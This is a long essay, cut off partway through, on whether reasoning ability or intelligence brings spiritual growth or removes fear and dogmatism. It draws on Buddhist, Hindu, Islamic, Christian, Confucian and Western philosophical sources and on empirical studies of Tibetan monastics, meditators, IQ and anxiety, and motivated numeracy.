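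Anālayo (2021), in *Hearing, Reflection, and Cultivation*, found that the scheme of three kinds of wisdom appears only once in the Pāli discourses, the scriptures of the Theravāda school, and concluded that it was not central to early Buddhism. Later writers disagreed about how the three kinds are related. One early Theravāda text puts reflection first and defines it as what a person works out without hearing it from anyone else. Writers of the Sarvāstivāda school, another early branch of Buddhism, put hearing first. Anālayo prefers their account, in which each kind draws on the others, and suspects that an error in oral transmission produced the Theravāda order.

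*Hearing, Reflection, and Cultivation* quotes the Indian philosopher Vasubandhu, who held that people should hear first, then reflect, and begin cultivation once they have reflected correctly. In this sequence, meditation deepens something a person has already understood. If reflection and cultivation were independent, a person might become free by meditating without much thought. Vasubandhu did not draw a sharp line between reasoning and practice, since much of what he counted as cultivation was itself a kind of thinking, at least at first.

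The Sarvāstivāda example of cultivation is the four absorptions, states of deep concentration. But concentration also has limits. People can concentrate well for other purposes, as snipers do, and Anālayo says absorption may produce no wisdom unless the meditator is also trying to free himself from defilements such as greed and hatred.

The *Saṅgītisutta*, which names the three kinds of wisdom, also lists three trainings: in ethics, in the mind (meaning concentration) and in wisdom. The trainings support one another. A monk who has been stealing from the storeroom worries about being caught, so he can't settle his mind enough to observe anything closely. In another discourse, the Buddha agrees with a brahmin that conduct and wisdom cleanse each other, as one hand washes the other. A gain in reasoning ability would help with part of the third training and do little for the first two.

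### The dull monk and the learned monk

The best-known Buddhist story about a slow learner is Ancient Buddhist Texts' *The Story about the Elder Culla Panthaka*, which comes from an old commentary. Cūḷapanthaka (the usual spelling) spent four months trying to memorise one verse, but he forgot each line when he learned the next. His elder brother, already an arahant, told him that he would never reach the goal and threw him out of the monastery. The Buddha met him as he was leaving, gave him a clean cloth, and told him to rub it while repeating "Removal of impurity!" When the cloth became dirty, Cūḷapanthaka realised that his own body had soiled it and that all things are impermanent. The Buddha then taught him that lust, hatred and delusion were the real dirt, and he became an arahant before the other monks had finished a meal.

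Whoever told the story of Cūḷapanthaka did not believe that awakening requires high intelligence. He did reason, drawing a conclusion about everything from one dirty cloth, but the inference was short. He gained complete knowledge of the scriptures at the moment of his awakening, so in this story learning results from spiritual growth rather than causing it.

In the stories, his insight comes partly from an earlier life as a king, when he wiped his forehead with a clean cloth and had the same thought about impermanence. He was reborn a dullard because in another life, when he was very wise, he mocked a slow monk who was trying to learn a text. In a parallel version, *Ekottarikāgama 20.12*, his brother complains about people who cannot keep the rules of conduct in mind, a more serious failing in a monk than a poor memory for verse.

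Ānanda, the Buddha's attendant, had the opposite gift. In the verses of Access to Insight's *Ananda*, he claims to know 84,000 teachings, 82,000 of them from the Buddha himself. After the Buddha's death, Kassapa chose 499 arahants to recite and preserve the teaching. The *Theravāda Vinayapiṭaka* says the monks asked him to add Ānanda, who was "still a learner", not yet an arahant, but knew a great deal. On the night before the assembly, Ānanda felt that a learner ought not to attend. He practised mindfulness of the body until the night was nearly over, and became an arahant as he was lying down, after his feet had left the ground but before his head touched the mattress.

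Ānanda's moral growth came before the last step of his spiritual growth. Before that night, the monks who recommended him had said that desire, anger, delusion and fear could not lead him astray. His learning was valuable too, since without his memory the assembly would have had far fewer discourses to recite, so his story is not a warning against book learning. His verses compare a man who has learned nothing to an ox that grows only in bulk, but also compare a learned man who despises the unlearned to a blind man holding a lamp.

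These stories are legends, so they are better evidence of what Buddhists believed than of what happened. The two monks differ mainly in memory, which is only one part of intelligence. Neither is famous for his skill in argument, and other Buddhists have considered argument indispensable.

### The Geluk defence of reasoning

Monks of the Geluk school of Tibetan Buddhism, to which the Dalai Lamas belong, may study and debate philosophy for twenty years. Tsongkhapa (1357–1419), who founded the school, attacked the idea that people can free themselves by emptying their minds of thought. A man who is afraid that there is a snake in his bedroom can calm down by thinking of nothing, but the fear comes back when he stops. He needs to turn on a lamp and search the room. Tsongkhapa thought that people must search for the self in the same way, and his *Great Treatise on the Stages of the Path* explains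 how. In simplified form, the argument runs:

1. People feel that they have a self that exists independently and owns their body and mind.
2. If there is such a self, it is either the same as the aggregates or different from them.
3. If it is the same, there must be several selves, and each of them ends whenever its aggregate changes.
4. If it is different, it should be possible to find it apart from the body and mind, and nobody can.
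5. So there is no such self.

Geluk teachers say the argument refutes something people do believe in, though a critic might deny this. They say a student will notice that he believes in it when someone wrongly accuses him of theft, because a very solid "I" then seems to be under attack.

Reaching the fifth step gives the student only an inference. He must then alternate between analysis and concentration until he perceives the conclusion directly, without conceptual thought. Tsongkhapa, borrowing an image from scripture, compared this change to a fire that is started by rubbing two sticks together and then burns them up. He also distinguished the innate sense of self, which even animals have without holding any theory, from beliefs about the self that people learn from philosophy. Refuting a theory removes only the learned beliefs.

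Geluk teaching holds that reasoning is necessary but not sufficient, and that students must also cultivate compassion and renunciation. This is a much stronger claim about the need for reasoning than Cūḷapanthaka's story makes. However, a survey of Tibetan monastics gives reason to doubt that the training removes the fear of death.

### Nārada's sorrow and Śaṅkara's student

The Upaniṣads, the ancient Hindu scriptures about the self and ultimate reality, contain a similar complaint about learning, although they teach that there is an unchanging self. In *Chāndogya Upaniṣad* 7.1, a different Nārada asks the sage Sanatkumāra to teach him. When Sanatkumāra asks what he already knows, Nārada lists the four Vedas, history, grammar, mathematics, logic, astronomy, the science of weapons, snake lore and other subjects. He says that he knows the sacred words but not the self. He is full of sorrow,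 and he has heard that whoever knows the self passes beyond it.

Nārada therefore believes he is missing one more piece of knowledge, a kind his other studies did not give him. Sanatkumāra calls everything on the list mere names and leads him, step by step, from speech and mind through meditation and understanding to the infinite. But at the end of the chapter, he shows Nārada the far shore of darkness after Nārada's stains have been wiped away, so the teaching involves more than knowledge.

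In *Kaṭha Upaniṣad* 1.2.23, the god of death tells a boy named Naciketas that nobody reaches the self through instruction, intelligence or much learning. He says the self is reached only by the person it chooses, which sounds like grace. In the next verse he adds that nobody reaches it without giving up bad conduct and calming the mind, which sounds like ethical discipline. But in the following chapter he says that people with sharp and subtle minds see the self, so he does not dismiss the intellect.

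The theologian Rāmānuja took the verse to mean that God chooses those who love him. The philosopher Śaṅkara, who probably lived in the eighth century, thought that the seeker chooses the self, by wanting it and nothing else. He didn't need grace here because he held that knowledge alone liberates. On his view, people are already identical with brahman, the one ultimate reality, and suffer only because they mistake themselves for a particular body and mind. A man who mistakes a rope for a snake at dusk can get rid of the snake only by seeing that it is a rope, not by a sacrifice or a good deed.

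Śaṅkara also used an old story, which Jones's *Education and the Strange Struggle of the Intellectual for Enlightenment* retells from the modern guru Sathya Sai Baba. Ten men cross a river and count themselves to make sure everyone is safe. Each forgets to count himself and gets nine, so they mourn a drowned friend until a passer-by counts ten. For Śaṅkara, a man who hears "you are the tenth" needs no further practice, because learning that fact ends his grief.

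Śaṅkara treats knowledge as sufficient for liberation, but only for a student who is ready to receive it. His commentary on the *Brahma Sūtra* requires four things of the student: the ability to tell the eternal from the passing, indifference to rewards in this life and the next, a group of virtues that includes calm, self-control, patience and faith, and a longing for liberation. A brilliant scholar who wants to be famous does not qualify. A student who does qualify has already lost most of his attachment, but Śaṅkara would say he still needs the knowledge because he still takes himself for a separate person who will die and be reborn.

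Śaṅkara argued that reasoning about ultimate reality has to rest on scripture, because clever people build arguments with great effort, cleverer people refute them, and others refute those in turn. But scholars of scripture also disagree, as he and Rāmānuja do over the verse in the *Kaṭha Upaniṣad*.

Modern Hindu teachers have often repeated the warning about intellect. Jones quotes Mirra Alfassa, known to her followers as the Mother, who thought that reason should govern people until they control their impulses, and then help them reach something higher. Her colleague Aurobindo thought that a debating mind cannot understand yoga. The yoga tradition also treats criticism of one's guru as the surest obstacle to progress, which Jones reports with approval. But a student who accepts this gives up her best way of spotting a fraudulent guru, and misconduct by some celebrated teachers shows that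 the danger is real.

### What al-Ghazālī and Augustine were missing

Al-Ghazālī (about 1058–1111) held one of the most prestigious teaching posts in the Islamic world, at the Niẓāmiyya college in Baghdad. In his autobiographical *Deliverance from Error*, he says that he mastered theology and philosophy and then read the works of the Sufis, the mystics of Islam, until he understood their doctrines as well as anyone could from books. He then saw that the most important part of Sufism could not be learned by study, but only by "tasting" it, which meant undergoing certain states and changing one's character.

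Al-Ghazālī uses medical examples to distinguish knowing what a state is from being in it. A sober man can define drunkenness as the effect of vapours rising from the stomach to the brain, while a drunk man is drunk without being able to define it. A sick doctor knows what health is and which medicines restore it, but he is still sick. In the same way, al-Ghazālī knew what renunciation was without having renounced anything.

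When al-Ghazali examined his motives, he found that he was teaching for fame and not for God. For about six months in 1095, he would decide to leave Baghdad one day and change his mind the next. Then he became unable to speak to his students and could scarcely eat, and his doctors gave up on treating him. He prayed, and he reports that when his own resolve had failed, God made it easy for him to turn away from position, wealth, children and friends. He had therefore lacked the strength to leave his post as well as first-hand experience, which he went to seek among the Sufis.

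Al-Ghazālī wrote this about ten years later, and he may have had other reasons for leaving. An assassin had killed his patron in 1092, and the scholar Farid Jabre has suggested that al-Ghazālī feared he would be killed too. Al-Ghazālī also did not reject reasoning. In the same book he defends mathematics and logic, and says that pious Muslims who reject them harm their religion.

Augustine tells a similar story in Book VIII of the *Confessions*, about the summer of 386, when he was teaching rhetoric in Milan. He had long excused himself from a Christian life because he was uncertain of the truth. Reading Platonist philosophers had helped settle his doubts, so he no longer had that excuse. He writes that he now wanted to be steadier in God, rather than more certain about him. He wanted a celibate life, and his desire for sex was the main thing holding him back. He explains that his will had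 gone wrong and produced lust, which became a habit as he indulged it, and then a necessity. He compares himself to a man who knows it is time to get up but sinks back into bed.

A visitor told Augustine and his friend Alypius about Antony, an Egyptian hermit, and about two officials who gave up their careers after reading his life. Augustine cried out that uneducated people were taking heaven by storm while the two of them, with all their learning, wallowed in the flesh. In the garden outside, he puzzled over why his hand obeyed his mind's orders but his mind did not obey its own order to will something. He concluded that he did not will it wholeheartedly. He insisted that both of his conflicting wills were his own, whereas the Manichaeans, a religious sect he had once belonged to, would have blamed a second, evil nature inside him.

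Augustine lacked an undivided will. He says he received it from God in a garden, when he heard a child's voice chanting "take and read", opened Paul's letters and found a passage about giving up lust. Aristotle thought that appetite often makes an akratic man, who acts against his better judgment, lose full awareness of what he knows, but Augustine remained aware of what he knew the whole time and wept over it. Scholars have questioned details of the scene because he does not describe the garden in the dialogues he wrote a few months later.

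If both men were honest, they are good counterexamples to the strict sufficiency claim. They were among the ablest minds of their time and believed what they thought they should, yet they did not change. Their explanations are less secure, because each already believed that God changes hearts when he wrote, and a man who had changed simply because he met a better argument would have given a different explanation.

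### Wang Yangming and Allan Kardec

The Chinese philosopher Wang Yangming (1472–1529) denied that there is a gap between knowing what is right and doing it. In *Instructions for Practical Living*, his student Xu Ai objects that many people know they should care for their parents but do not. Wang replies that such people do not yet know. He says that seeing a beautiful colour is knowledge and loving it is action, but nobody sees the colour first and then decides to love it. Likewise, a man is disgusted as soon as he smells something foul, but a man with a blocked nose feels no disgust because he does not smell it.

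Wang worried that students who planned to finish learning before they acted would die having done neither. His view resembles Socrates' and risks the same circularity. The example of the blocked nose avoids it, because we can test a man's sense of smell separately from his disgust. It is much harder to test what a son knows when he neglects his mother but can describe exactly what she needs.

Even if Wang is right, his view gives little support to the sufficiency claim. He thought that everyone is born with moral knowledge but selfish desires obscure it, so people need to clear away those desires rather than become cleverer. He compared sages to pure gold, with weight standing for ability. The legendary emperors Yao and Shun might weigh ten thousand pounds and Confucius nine thousand, but their purity makes them sages, and an ordinary person who weighs an ounce can be just as pure. He complained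 that scholars who try to add weight by accumulating knowledge often become more selfish.

Allan Kardec, the French educator who founded spiritism, came much closer to the sufficiency claim. His 1857 book, *The Spirits' Book*, is a series of questions with answers he attributed to spirits. In question 780 of Kardecpedia's edition, he asks whether moral progress always follows intellectual progress. The answer is that moral progress "is the result, but it does not always follow it immediately". According to the answer, intelligence lets people understand good and evil, so they can choose between the two and are more responsible for what they do. Kardec then asks why the most enlightened nations are often the worst behaved. The reply is that people may use their intelligence to do evil until their moral sense develops, and that the two balance out over time.

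This is a reasonable account of how intelligence could contribute to moral growth. A child who works out that his joke humiliated someone can now choose not to repeat it. But he could also choose to repeat it, and Kardec gives no reason why understanding should eventually lead people to choose well. He also sets no time limit, and because Spiritists believe in reincarnation, a brilliant man who is still cruel when he dies can always improve in a later life. No biography could therefore count against Kardec's claim.

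### Practice, discipline, grace or a different kind of knowledge

Apart from Kardec, all these writers hold that a person can master a teaching and still lack what matters, and even Kardec allows that moral progress can lag behind intellectual progress. Most of them, including the people who told the story of Cūḷapanthaka, also give understanding some role. Their agreement is weak evidence that learning is not enough. The very learned men among them had little to gain by admitting that their learning had failed them, but monasteries and gurus have an obvious interest in teaching that people need more than books.

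Contemplative traditions would give different advice to a brilliant professor who is vain and afraid of death. A Buddhist teacher would have her keep the precepts and meditate, and would expect the change to take years. Śaṅkara would first have her give up wanting prizes, after which a single sentence might be enough. Wang Yangming would tell her to visit her mother this afternoon, since she already knows she should. Augustine would tell her to pray but could not promise that anything she did would work, because grace is a gift.

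Practice and ethical discipline are the easiest of these to study. If they are the missing element, people who take them up should become kinder and less fearful than similar people who do not, whatever their intelligence. Researchers have begun to run trials of meditation. No such prediction follows from grace, since God may give it to anyone or to no one. Al-Ghazālī's tasting and the Buddhists' insight are harder to assess, because only the person who has the knowledge can observe it directly. Other people have to judge by its effects, and they can be wrong, as the elders were when Khemaka convinced them that he was fully awakened although he could still feel the "I am" in himself.

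## Can reasoning remove fear and attachment?

The Stoics thought that passions are judgements. If they were right, good enough reasoning could remove fear and attachment completely. But they would have had trouble explaining the Buddhist monk Khemaka, who still felt that he had a self after he had stopped believing in one.

### The Stoics on false judgements

Chrysippus, who led the Stoic school in the third century BC, held that a man who fears death judges that something bad is coming and that it is right to shrink from it. A man who longs for a bigger house judges that the house would be good and that it is right to reach for it. The Stoics thought such judgements were false, because only virtue is good and only vice is bad. A sensible man would rather avoid death and poverty, but neither can make his life a bad one. Once he sees this, he has no fear left, just as a child who learns that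 seven eights are fifty-six does not have to get rid of his old answer separately.

Epictetus, a Stoic teacher born into slavery, applied this kind of reasoning to attachment. His *Handbook* tells people to start with a favourite jug and remind themselves that it is only a jug, so they won't be upset when it breaks. It then tells them to remember, when they kiss their wives or children, that they are kissing mortals.

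Chrysippus himself noticed that grief fades even when the judgement behind it stays the same. A father who lost his son ten years ago still judges that something terrible happened. If grief were nothing but that judgement, it should be as strong as ever. The Stoics answered that the judgement has to be "fresh". But the father believes the same thing he always did, so something besides the content of his belief must affect how much he grieves.

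The Roman writer Aulus Gellius tells of crossing the Adriatic in a violent storm with a well-known Stoic, who turned as pale as the other passengers. Afterwards the philosopher explained himself with a book by Epictetus, who held that sudden danger shakes even a wise man before he has time to judge, but that he then refuses to accept that anything terrible is happening. This explains a moment's fright well. But if the philosopher had trembled all night while calmly judging that drowning is no evil, we could deny that he was afraid only by defining fear to require a belief that he faced something bad.

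The Stoics also did not think cleverness was enough to get the judgements right. Chrysippus was one of the best logicians of the ancient world, but according to Plutarch he never claimed that he or any of his teachers was wise in the required sense.

### Epicurus and Parfit on death

Epicurus argued that the fear of death rests on a mistake. In his view, something can be good or bad for a person only if he experiences it. Death ends all experience, so being dead cannot be bad for him, and it makes no sense to dread something that will do him no harm. Wilkinson (2023), in *Grief and the inconsolation of philosophy*, quotes Epicurus's claim that understanding this makes life enjoyable by "taking away the yearning after immortality". Lucretius, a Roman follower of Epicurus, added that nobody is distressed about the ages before his own birth, and that the time after death will be no different.

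The usual objection to Epicurus is that death is bad because of what it takes away. If a woman of thirty dies painlessly in her sleep, she may lose fifty good years. The philosopher Thomas Nagel held a view of this kind, on which death cancels possible goods. Epicurus could reply that nobody is left to miss them, and philosophers still disagree about whether that answers the objection. His argument seems to help people who imagine being dead as a dark and lonely experience, but it does much less for people who simply want the fifty years. The philosopher Jeffrie Murphy called the similar consolation that the dead feel no pain "inane", since fearing death is different from fearing pain.

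Wilkinson separates two claims that people often confuse: that an argument shows it would be rational to care less about death, and that thinking the argument through makes people care less. The second claim is psychological, and it could be false even if the argument is perfect.

The Oxford philosopher Derek Parfit claimed in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that reasoning can remove both fear and attachment. He argued that whether some future person is me depends only on physical and psychological connections between that person and me now, such as memories and intentions, and not on a further fact such as a soul. These connections come in degrees, so a man of thirty may be only loosely connected to himself at eighty. Parfit then redescribed his own death as the fact that, after a certain time, no experiences will be connected in the right ways to his present ones. In that description, he wrote,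 "my death seems to disappear".

Parfit reported that before his change of belief, his life had seemed like a glass tunnel with darkness at the end, and he was moving through it faster every year. Afterwards the walls vanished, other people felt closer, and he cared less about the rest of his own life and more about theirs. This is the best testimony available that an argument can reduce fear, and it also describes moral growth. But it comes from one man who had spent years on the argument, and an unusually impersonal temperament might explain both why he found it convincing and why it comforted him.

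Parfit had less success with another argument. He imagined a man called Timeless, who cares about his past as much as his future. Timeless would not much mind dying tomorrow, because he could still enjoy looking back over his whole life. Parfit thought we would be better off if we were like Timeless, but admitted that he, like everyone else, was fairly indifferent to his own past suffering.

Parfit also tried to comfort other people. When the novelist Joyce Carol Oates's husband died, Parfit wrote to her that a dead person is not less real because they are not real now, just as people in New Zealand are not less real because they are not here. She thought the letter was sincere, but said that some people would find it heartless. Wilkinson worries that such arguments relieve grief only by weakening the attachment to the person who has died. The philosopher Samuel Scheffler similarly asks why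 someone like Timeless would seek out his friends if remembering past evenings with them were just as good.

Not all love is attachment in the contemplative sense, since most widows do not think they were unwise to love their husbands. So an argument that ended someone's grief would not obviously help them grow spiritually. Wilkinson retells a story about Satsujo, an eighteenth-century Japanese Buddhist whom people considered enlightened. When she wept loudly for her dead granddaughter, a neighbour told her it looked bad. She called him a bald fool and said her tears were better for the girl than incense and flowers.

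### Spinoza and the man in the cage

The Dutch philosopher Baruch Spinoza (1632–1677) agreed with the Stoics that understanding can free people from fear, but thought they were wrong to expect complete command over the emotions. In proposition 7 of Part IV of his *Ethics*, he argues that only an opposite and stronger emotion can restrain or remove an emotion. In proposition 14, he applies this to moral knowledge, which he says cannot restrain an emotion just by being true, but only in so far as it is itself an emotion. For example, a man who is afraid of the dentist may know that his tooth will get worse, but not make an appointment until he fears an abscess more than the drill.

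Spinoza compares this to how the sun looks. It seems to be about two hundred feet away, and it still seems that close after we learn the real distance and correct our belief.

Hume's *Treatise* describes a man in an iron cage hung from a high tower, who trembles even though he knows he cannot fall. We could test whether he half believes he will fall, as a Stoic might say, by offering him a bet. If he would stake a year's wages on the cage holding, even with shaking hands, he has both the right belief and the fear. Many people with phobias are probably in this position. A woman can know that the spider in her bath is harmless and still be unable to pick it up. Therapists usually treat her by bringing her closer to spiders in small steps, not by giving her better information about them.

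Wilkinson suggests that the fear of death may resist reason in the same way. But the man in the cage is not going to fall, whereas everyone is going to die, so if fearing death involves a mistake, the mistake is thinking that death is bad. A bet can't show whether someone really believes that death isn't bad.

Spinoza thought that understanding has an emotional force of its own, whereas Hume thought that reason alone can never oppose a passion. Spinoza says that sadness over a loss lessens when a person sees that nothing could have prevented it. Similarly, he says, nobody pities a baby for being unable to talk, because everyone regards this as natural and necessary. He also recommends memorising maxims about how to live, and often imagining common dangers and how to meet them with courage, so that the right thought comes to mind when it is needed. On this account, a better reasoner has more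 understanding to draw on, but whether it overcomes a particular fear depends on how strong the fear is.

### What Tibetan monastics believed and feared

If Parfit and the Buddhists are right, people who deny that they have a lasting self should fear death less and be more generous. Nichols, Strohminger and colleagues (2018) tested this prediction in *Death and the Self*. They asked 520 people about the self: 101 Americans, 60 Hindus from around Varanasi in India, 99 Bhutanese, 200 lay Tibetans, and 60 Tibetan monastics from monasteries in India.

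Each person thought about their personality, tastes, values and ambitions, then rated how connected they were to the person they would be in a week, a year and five years, from 0 (completely different) to 100 (exactly the same). They also said how much they agreed that they had an essential core that never changes. Almost the same group then ticked the thoughts they used to reassure themselves about death, one of which was that no self stays the same over time.

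The researchers used larger samples for the questions about death. A group of 1,585 people, including 300 monastics, completed a 31-item scale about what frightened them in the prospect of dying in a year. Four of the items concerned the destruction of the self. Finally, 1,181 people, including 240 monastics, imagined that they had six months to live and owned the only dose of a medicine that would give them six more. They could keep it or give it to a stranger with the same disease. They made this choice ten times, as the benefit to the stranger rose from a month or less to more than five years.

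| Group | Connectedness to future self (0–100) | Belief in an unchanging core (1–7) | Use no-self to cope with death | Fear of destruction of the self (1–7) | Would always keep the medicine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tibetan monastics | 6.1 | 1.71 | 95% | 5.74 | 72.1% |
| Lay Tibetans | 49.0 | 3.11 | 45% | 3.04 | not asked |
| Bhutanese | 52.1 | 2.99 | 75% | 3.63 | not asked |
| Hindus | 56.8 | 5.38 | 67% | 3.27 | 34.3% |
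| Christian Americans | 78.7 (all Americans) | 5.45 (all Americans) | 0% | 3.11 | 25.7% |
| Nonreligious Americans | 78.7 (all Americans) | 5.45 (all Americans) | 9% | 3.33 | 31.2% |

The monastics denied the self more firmly than any other group, and nearly all of them said that this helped them face death. Yet they also feared the destruction of the self much more than the other groups did, and were the least willing to give up the medicine. The researchers had predicted the opposite of both results. They also asked 30 senior Tibetan scholars to answer as a good Buddhist should, and the scholars' answers on the fear items averaged only 2.23.

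The monastics had a greater fear of death than any other group only on the four items about the self, although the paper's abstract states the finding without this limit. On all 31 items together, which also cover worries such as what will happen to one's family, the monastics scored about the same as most of the other groups. This is still awkward for the theory, because the doctrine of no-self should make the destruction of the self in particular less frightening, and at best the monastics were no less afraid of death overall.

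### Reasons to doubt the result, and ways to explain it

Every monastic answered 0 for five years from now. Since their average across the three periods was 6.1, their average for one week was at most about 18. Hardly anyone's tastes and ambitions change that much in a week, so the monastics were probably stating the doctrine rather than describing themselves. The checklist has a similar weakness. Two thirds of the Hindus ticked the thought that no self stays the same, although as a group they firmly believed in an unchanging core. Ticking a reassuring thought evidently doesn't show that a person believes it, let alone that it comforts them.

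The fear scale may have confused some people. On the questions about a core self, a high number meant agreement, but on the fear scale 1 meant "totally correct" and 7 meant "totally incorrect". The researchers reversed the fear scores afterwards, so an unafraid person who read the scale backwards would have scored as very afraid. If all the monastics had misread it, their true average would have been 2.26, almost exactly what the scholars recommended. There is no evidence that this happened, and the lay Tibetans, who also answered in Tibetan, did not show the same pattern. Misreading the scale also could not explain why so many monastics kept the medicine.

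The groups differ in more than doctrine. Monastics live in celibate communities under a strict routine, and the Americans answered online while everyone else used paper. Lay Tibetans had the lowest average on the four fear items, so being Tibetan does not explain the monastics' fear. But the researchers never asked lay Buddhists about the medicine, so nobody knows whether the monastics were less generous than other Tibetans. The choice was hypothetical, too. A monk might keep the medicine because he thinks he could help many people with six more months, or because he is more honest than most about what he would do. Nichols and colleagues consider both possibilities, and suggest that future studies measure actual behaviour and make the stranger a fellow Buddhist.

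"Death and the Self" explains the monastics' fear of death by proposing that they sincerely deny the self but still feel that they have one. Remembering a first kiss makes it seem that the same person was there, whatever one's philosophy. The paper quotes Milarepa, a famous Tibetan yogi, who was overwhelmed with grief when he found his mother's bones. The doctrine of no-self might even increase the fear. A monk may lose confidence that anything of him continues into the next life but still feel that he is one person throughout this one. Death would then threaten the only self he feels he has, while a Christian or a Hindu can expect a soul to survive. The monastics believed in an afterlife as much as the other religious groups did, so this explanation requires them to believe that something is reborn without feeling that it will be them.

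The explanation fits Tsongkhapa's view that argument alone does not remove the innate sense of self. None of the monastics in the study was a long-term meditator, so a Geluk teacher could accept all the numbers in the table and would say that the monastics had finished the reasoning but not yet done the meditation.

Other explanations do not depend on a hidden sense of self. Wilkinson suggests that regular meditation on dying might keep death in a monk's mind and make him more anxious. Believing in a succession of selves might also give a person more deaths to worry about. Brons (2014) argues in *The Incoherence of Denying My Death* that Buddhism does not actually respond to the fear of death by denying that there is anyone to die. If so, the prediction was wrong from the start.

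All these explanations concern belief, not intelligence. The study didn't test the monastics' intelligence, so it can't show whether the more intelligent ones were more or less afraid. But it does count against one way intelligence might lead to spiritual growth, in which a good reasoner follows the argument, accepts its conclusion and stops being afraid.

### Fear of death in people who meditate

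There seems to be no direct replication of the Nichols study, but several research groups have since tested people with long contemplative practice. In an experiment at the University of Haifa, volunteers watched a screen while a scanner recorded their brain's magnetic activity. Below a word, the same face appeared several times, followed by a slightly altered one. The brain normally reacts to the altered face within about a third of a second. In ordinary volunteers, the researchers could not detect this reaction when the word concerned death and the face was the volunteer's own. They took this as a sign that the brain automatically treats death as something that happens to other people. *Training the embodied self in its impermanence* (2025) reports that the reaction was present in 38 experienced meditators and interprets this as acceptance of death.

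*Intact neurophysiological markers of death denial in long-term ayahuasca users* (Dor-Ziderman, David and Berkovich-Ohana, 2025) repeated the experiment with 50 people who had often taken ayahuasca, a hallucinogenic drink from the Amazon. They said they feared death less than the ordinary volunteers did, and even less than the meditators did, but their brain responses looked like those of the ordinary volunteers. So people who say they have lost their fear may still have some automatic defence against the thought of their own death. The brain measure may also have little to do with fear, since it did not correlate with how afraid the ayahuasca users said they were.

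*Contemplative Practice and Responses to Mortality Salience* (Puvia, Simione and colleagues, 2026) compared 24 Sufi meditators in northern Iran with 31 non-meditators. After a reminder of death, the Sufis reported less anxiety than the non-meditators but had more thoughts about death. The researchers measured anxiety only after the reminder, so the Sufis may already have been calmer before it. Their test for thoughts of death is also of uncertain value because, according to *Registered Replication Report* (Rife, 2025), no earlier study with a plan published in advance had confirmed findings of that kind.

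These Sufis think of death as a reunion with God, which is nearly the opposite of expecting no self to survive. *Advanced Meditators' meaning, sense, and emotions related to the end of life* reports that 40% of the 45 experienced practitioners interviewed believed that consciousness continues after the body dies, which was the most common view. If such people are calm about death, it may be because they do not expect it to be the end.

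We can't tell from these groups whether practice caused the calm, because fearful people may be less likely to take up meditation or more likely to give it up. A randomised trial avoids this problem, and *Effects of Mindful Practices on Terror of Mortality* (Anālayo, Medvedev and colleagues, 2022) reports one that used brief mindfulness exercises. *Embracing change*, a later paper on ayahuasca users, cites it as evidence that such training reduces self-reported fear of death. *Death anxiety as mediator* links lower fear of death to giving up desires, which is closer to what the Buddha recommended than believing a theory about the self.

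### Are more intelligent people less anxious?

Many people think that very intelligent people are more anxious than others, perhaps because they can imagine more things going wrong. Some studies have seemed to confirm this, but a survey of a high-IQ club, for example, reaches only people who chose to join. *High intelligence is not associated with a greater propensity* (Williams and Peyre, 2022) used the UK Biobank, a health study of about 500,000 British people aged 40 to 69, to compare 16,137 people who scored at least two standard deviations above the mean for their age, a level about one person in 44 reaches, with people in the ordinary range. Co-author Franck Ramus calls it the largest study of high IQ in the world, according to LSCP, the Paris laboratory that ran it.

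The highly intelligent people were no more likely than people in the ordinary range to have any of the mental disorders the researchers examined, and they were less likely to have anxiety disorders. Their odds of general anxiety were 0.69 times as high, so if 10% of people in the ordinary range had it, about 7% of the highly intelligent would. Post-traumatic stress was also less common among them, by a similar margin.

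Other studies have mostly had similar results. Clearer Thinking, an organisation that publishes reviews of psychological research, describes one in which girls with higher cognitive ability grew up to have fewer symptoms of anxiety and depression, but boys with higher ability did not. In a larger study of 5,793 people, those who had scored higher for cognitive ability as children reported fewer mental health problems as adults, yet were slightly more likely to have been diagnosed with depression by age 50, perhaps because they were more willing to see a doctor.

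Highly intelligent people in the Biobank were less anxious, but they were also less likely to have suffered abuse in childhood or serious trauma later, and a safer life could explain much of their calm. Anxiety can also make people do worse on tests. The finding therefore doesn't show that intelligence cures anxiety. An anxiety disorder also differs from the ordinary fear and clinging that contemplative traditions try to loosen. A man who is rich and healthy can sleep soundly and still be so attached to his money that he falls apart when he loses it.

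*Study reveals subtle genetic link between intelligence and mental health* (Hedrih, 2024) reports that among Dutch twins, people with higher intelligence had slightly fewer psychological problems, mainly because the same genes influenced both. Those genes might make people less anxious by making them more intelligent, or they might affect anxiety separately. If the effects are separate, a drug that raised someone's intelligence would not reduce their anxiety.

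## Does greater reasoning ability loosen dogmatic commitments?

A man who believes that immigrants commit most of the crime in his city might read police figures showing that they do not. If he reasons well, he might understand the figures and drop the belief, or he might find faults in them that a weaker reasoner would miss. If better reasoners follow the evidence, those with opposite politics should agree about facts more often than weaker reasoners with opposite politics do, but if they use their skill to defend what their group believes, they should agree less often.

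The hopeful view would support part of the sufficiency claim, because spiritual growth includes holding beliefs less dogmatically. Buddhists, for example, count some attachments to views among the ten fetters. *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government* (Kahan, Peters and colleagues, 2017) reports an experiment for which the two views predict different results.

Kahan and colleagues call the hopeful view the science comprehension thesis. On this view, people disagree about gun control or nuclear waste because many of them cannot follow the science and rely on quick impressions. On their own view, the identity-protective cognition thesis, people follow the science well enough until the answer to a factual question becomes a sign of loyalty to a group. A rancher's opinion about climate change has no effect on the climate, but if all his neighbours think it is a hoax, he could lose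 friends and customers by disagreeing. He therefore has a reason to believe what they believe, and if he is clever, he is better able to do so. Kahan and colleagues think that few factual questions become tests of loyalty. Americans of all parties agree, for example, that antibiotics cure bacterial infections.

### The skin cream and the gun ban

The researchers recruited 1,111 American adults online in 2013. They asked about each person's party and ideology and tested their numeracy, the ability and inclination to reason with numbers. Numeracy overlaps with intelligence, but people also score higher on the test if they check their first impressions, which some intelligent people rarely do.

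Each person then read about one imaginary study. In one version, some patients with a skin rash had used a new cream for two weeks and others had not. The participants saw only the four counts in the middle columns of this table:

| | Rash got better | Rash got worse | Total | Share who got better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Used the cream | 223 | 75 | 298 | 74.8% |
| Did not use the cream | 107 | 21 | 128 | 83.6% |

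They had to say whether people who used the cream were more likely to get better or to get worse than people who did not. The right method is to compare the share of each group that got better. That was 74.8% (223/298) of the people who used the cream and 83.6% (107/128) of those who did not, so patients did worse with the cream. Many people look only at the top row and conclude that the cream works because 223 is much more than 75, but rashes often clear up on their own, so the bottom row is needed for comparison. Others compare 223 with 107, forgetting that more than twice as many people used the cream.

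The researchers chose the numbers so that both shortcuts would give the wrong answer. Some participants saw the same four numbers with the column headings swapped. In that version the cream helped, since 25.2% of users got better compared with 16.4% of non-users, but it looks harmful because 223 users got worse.

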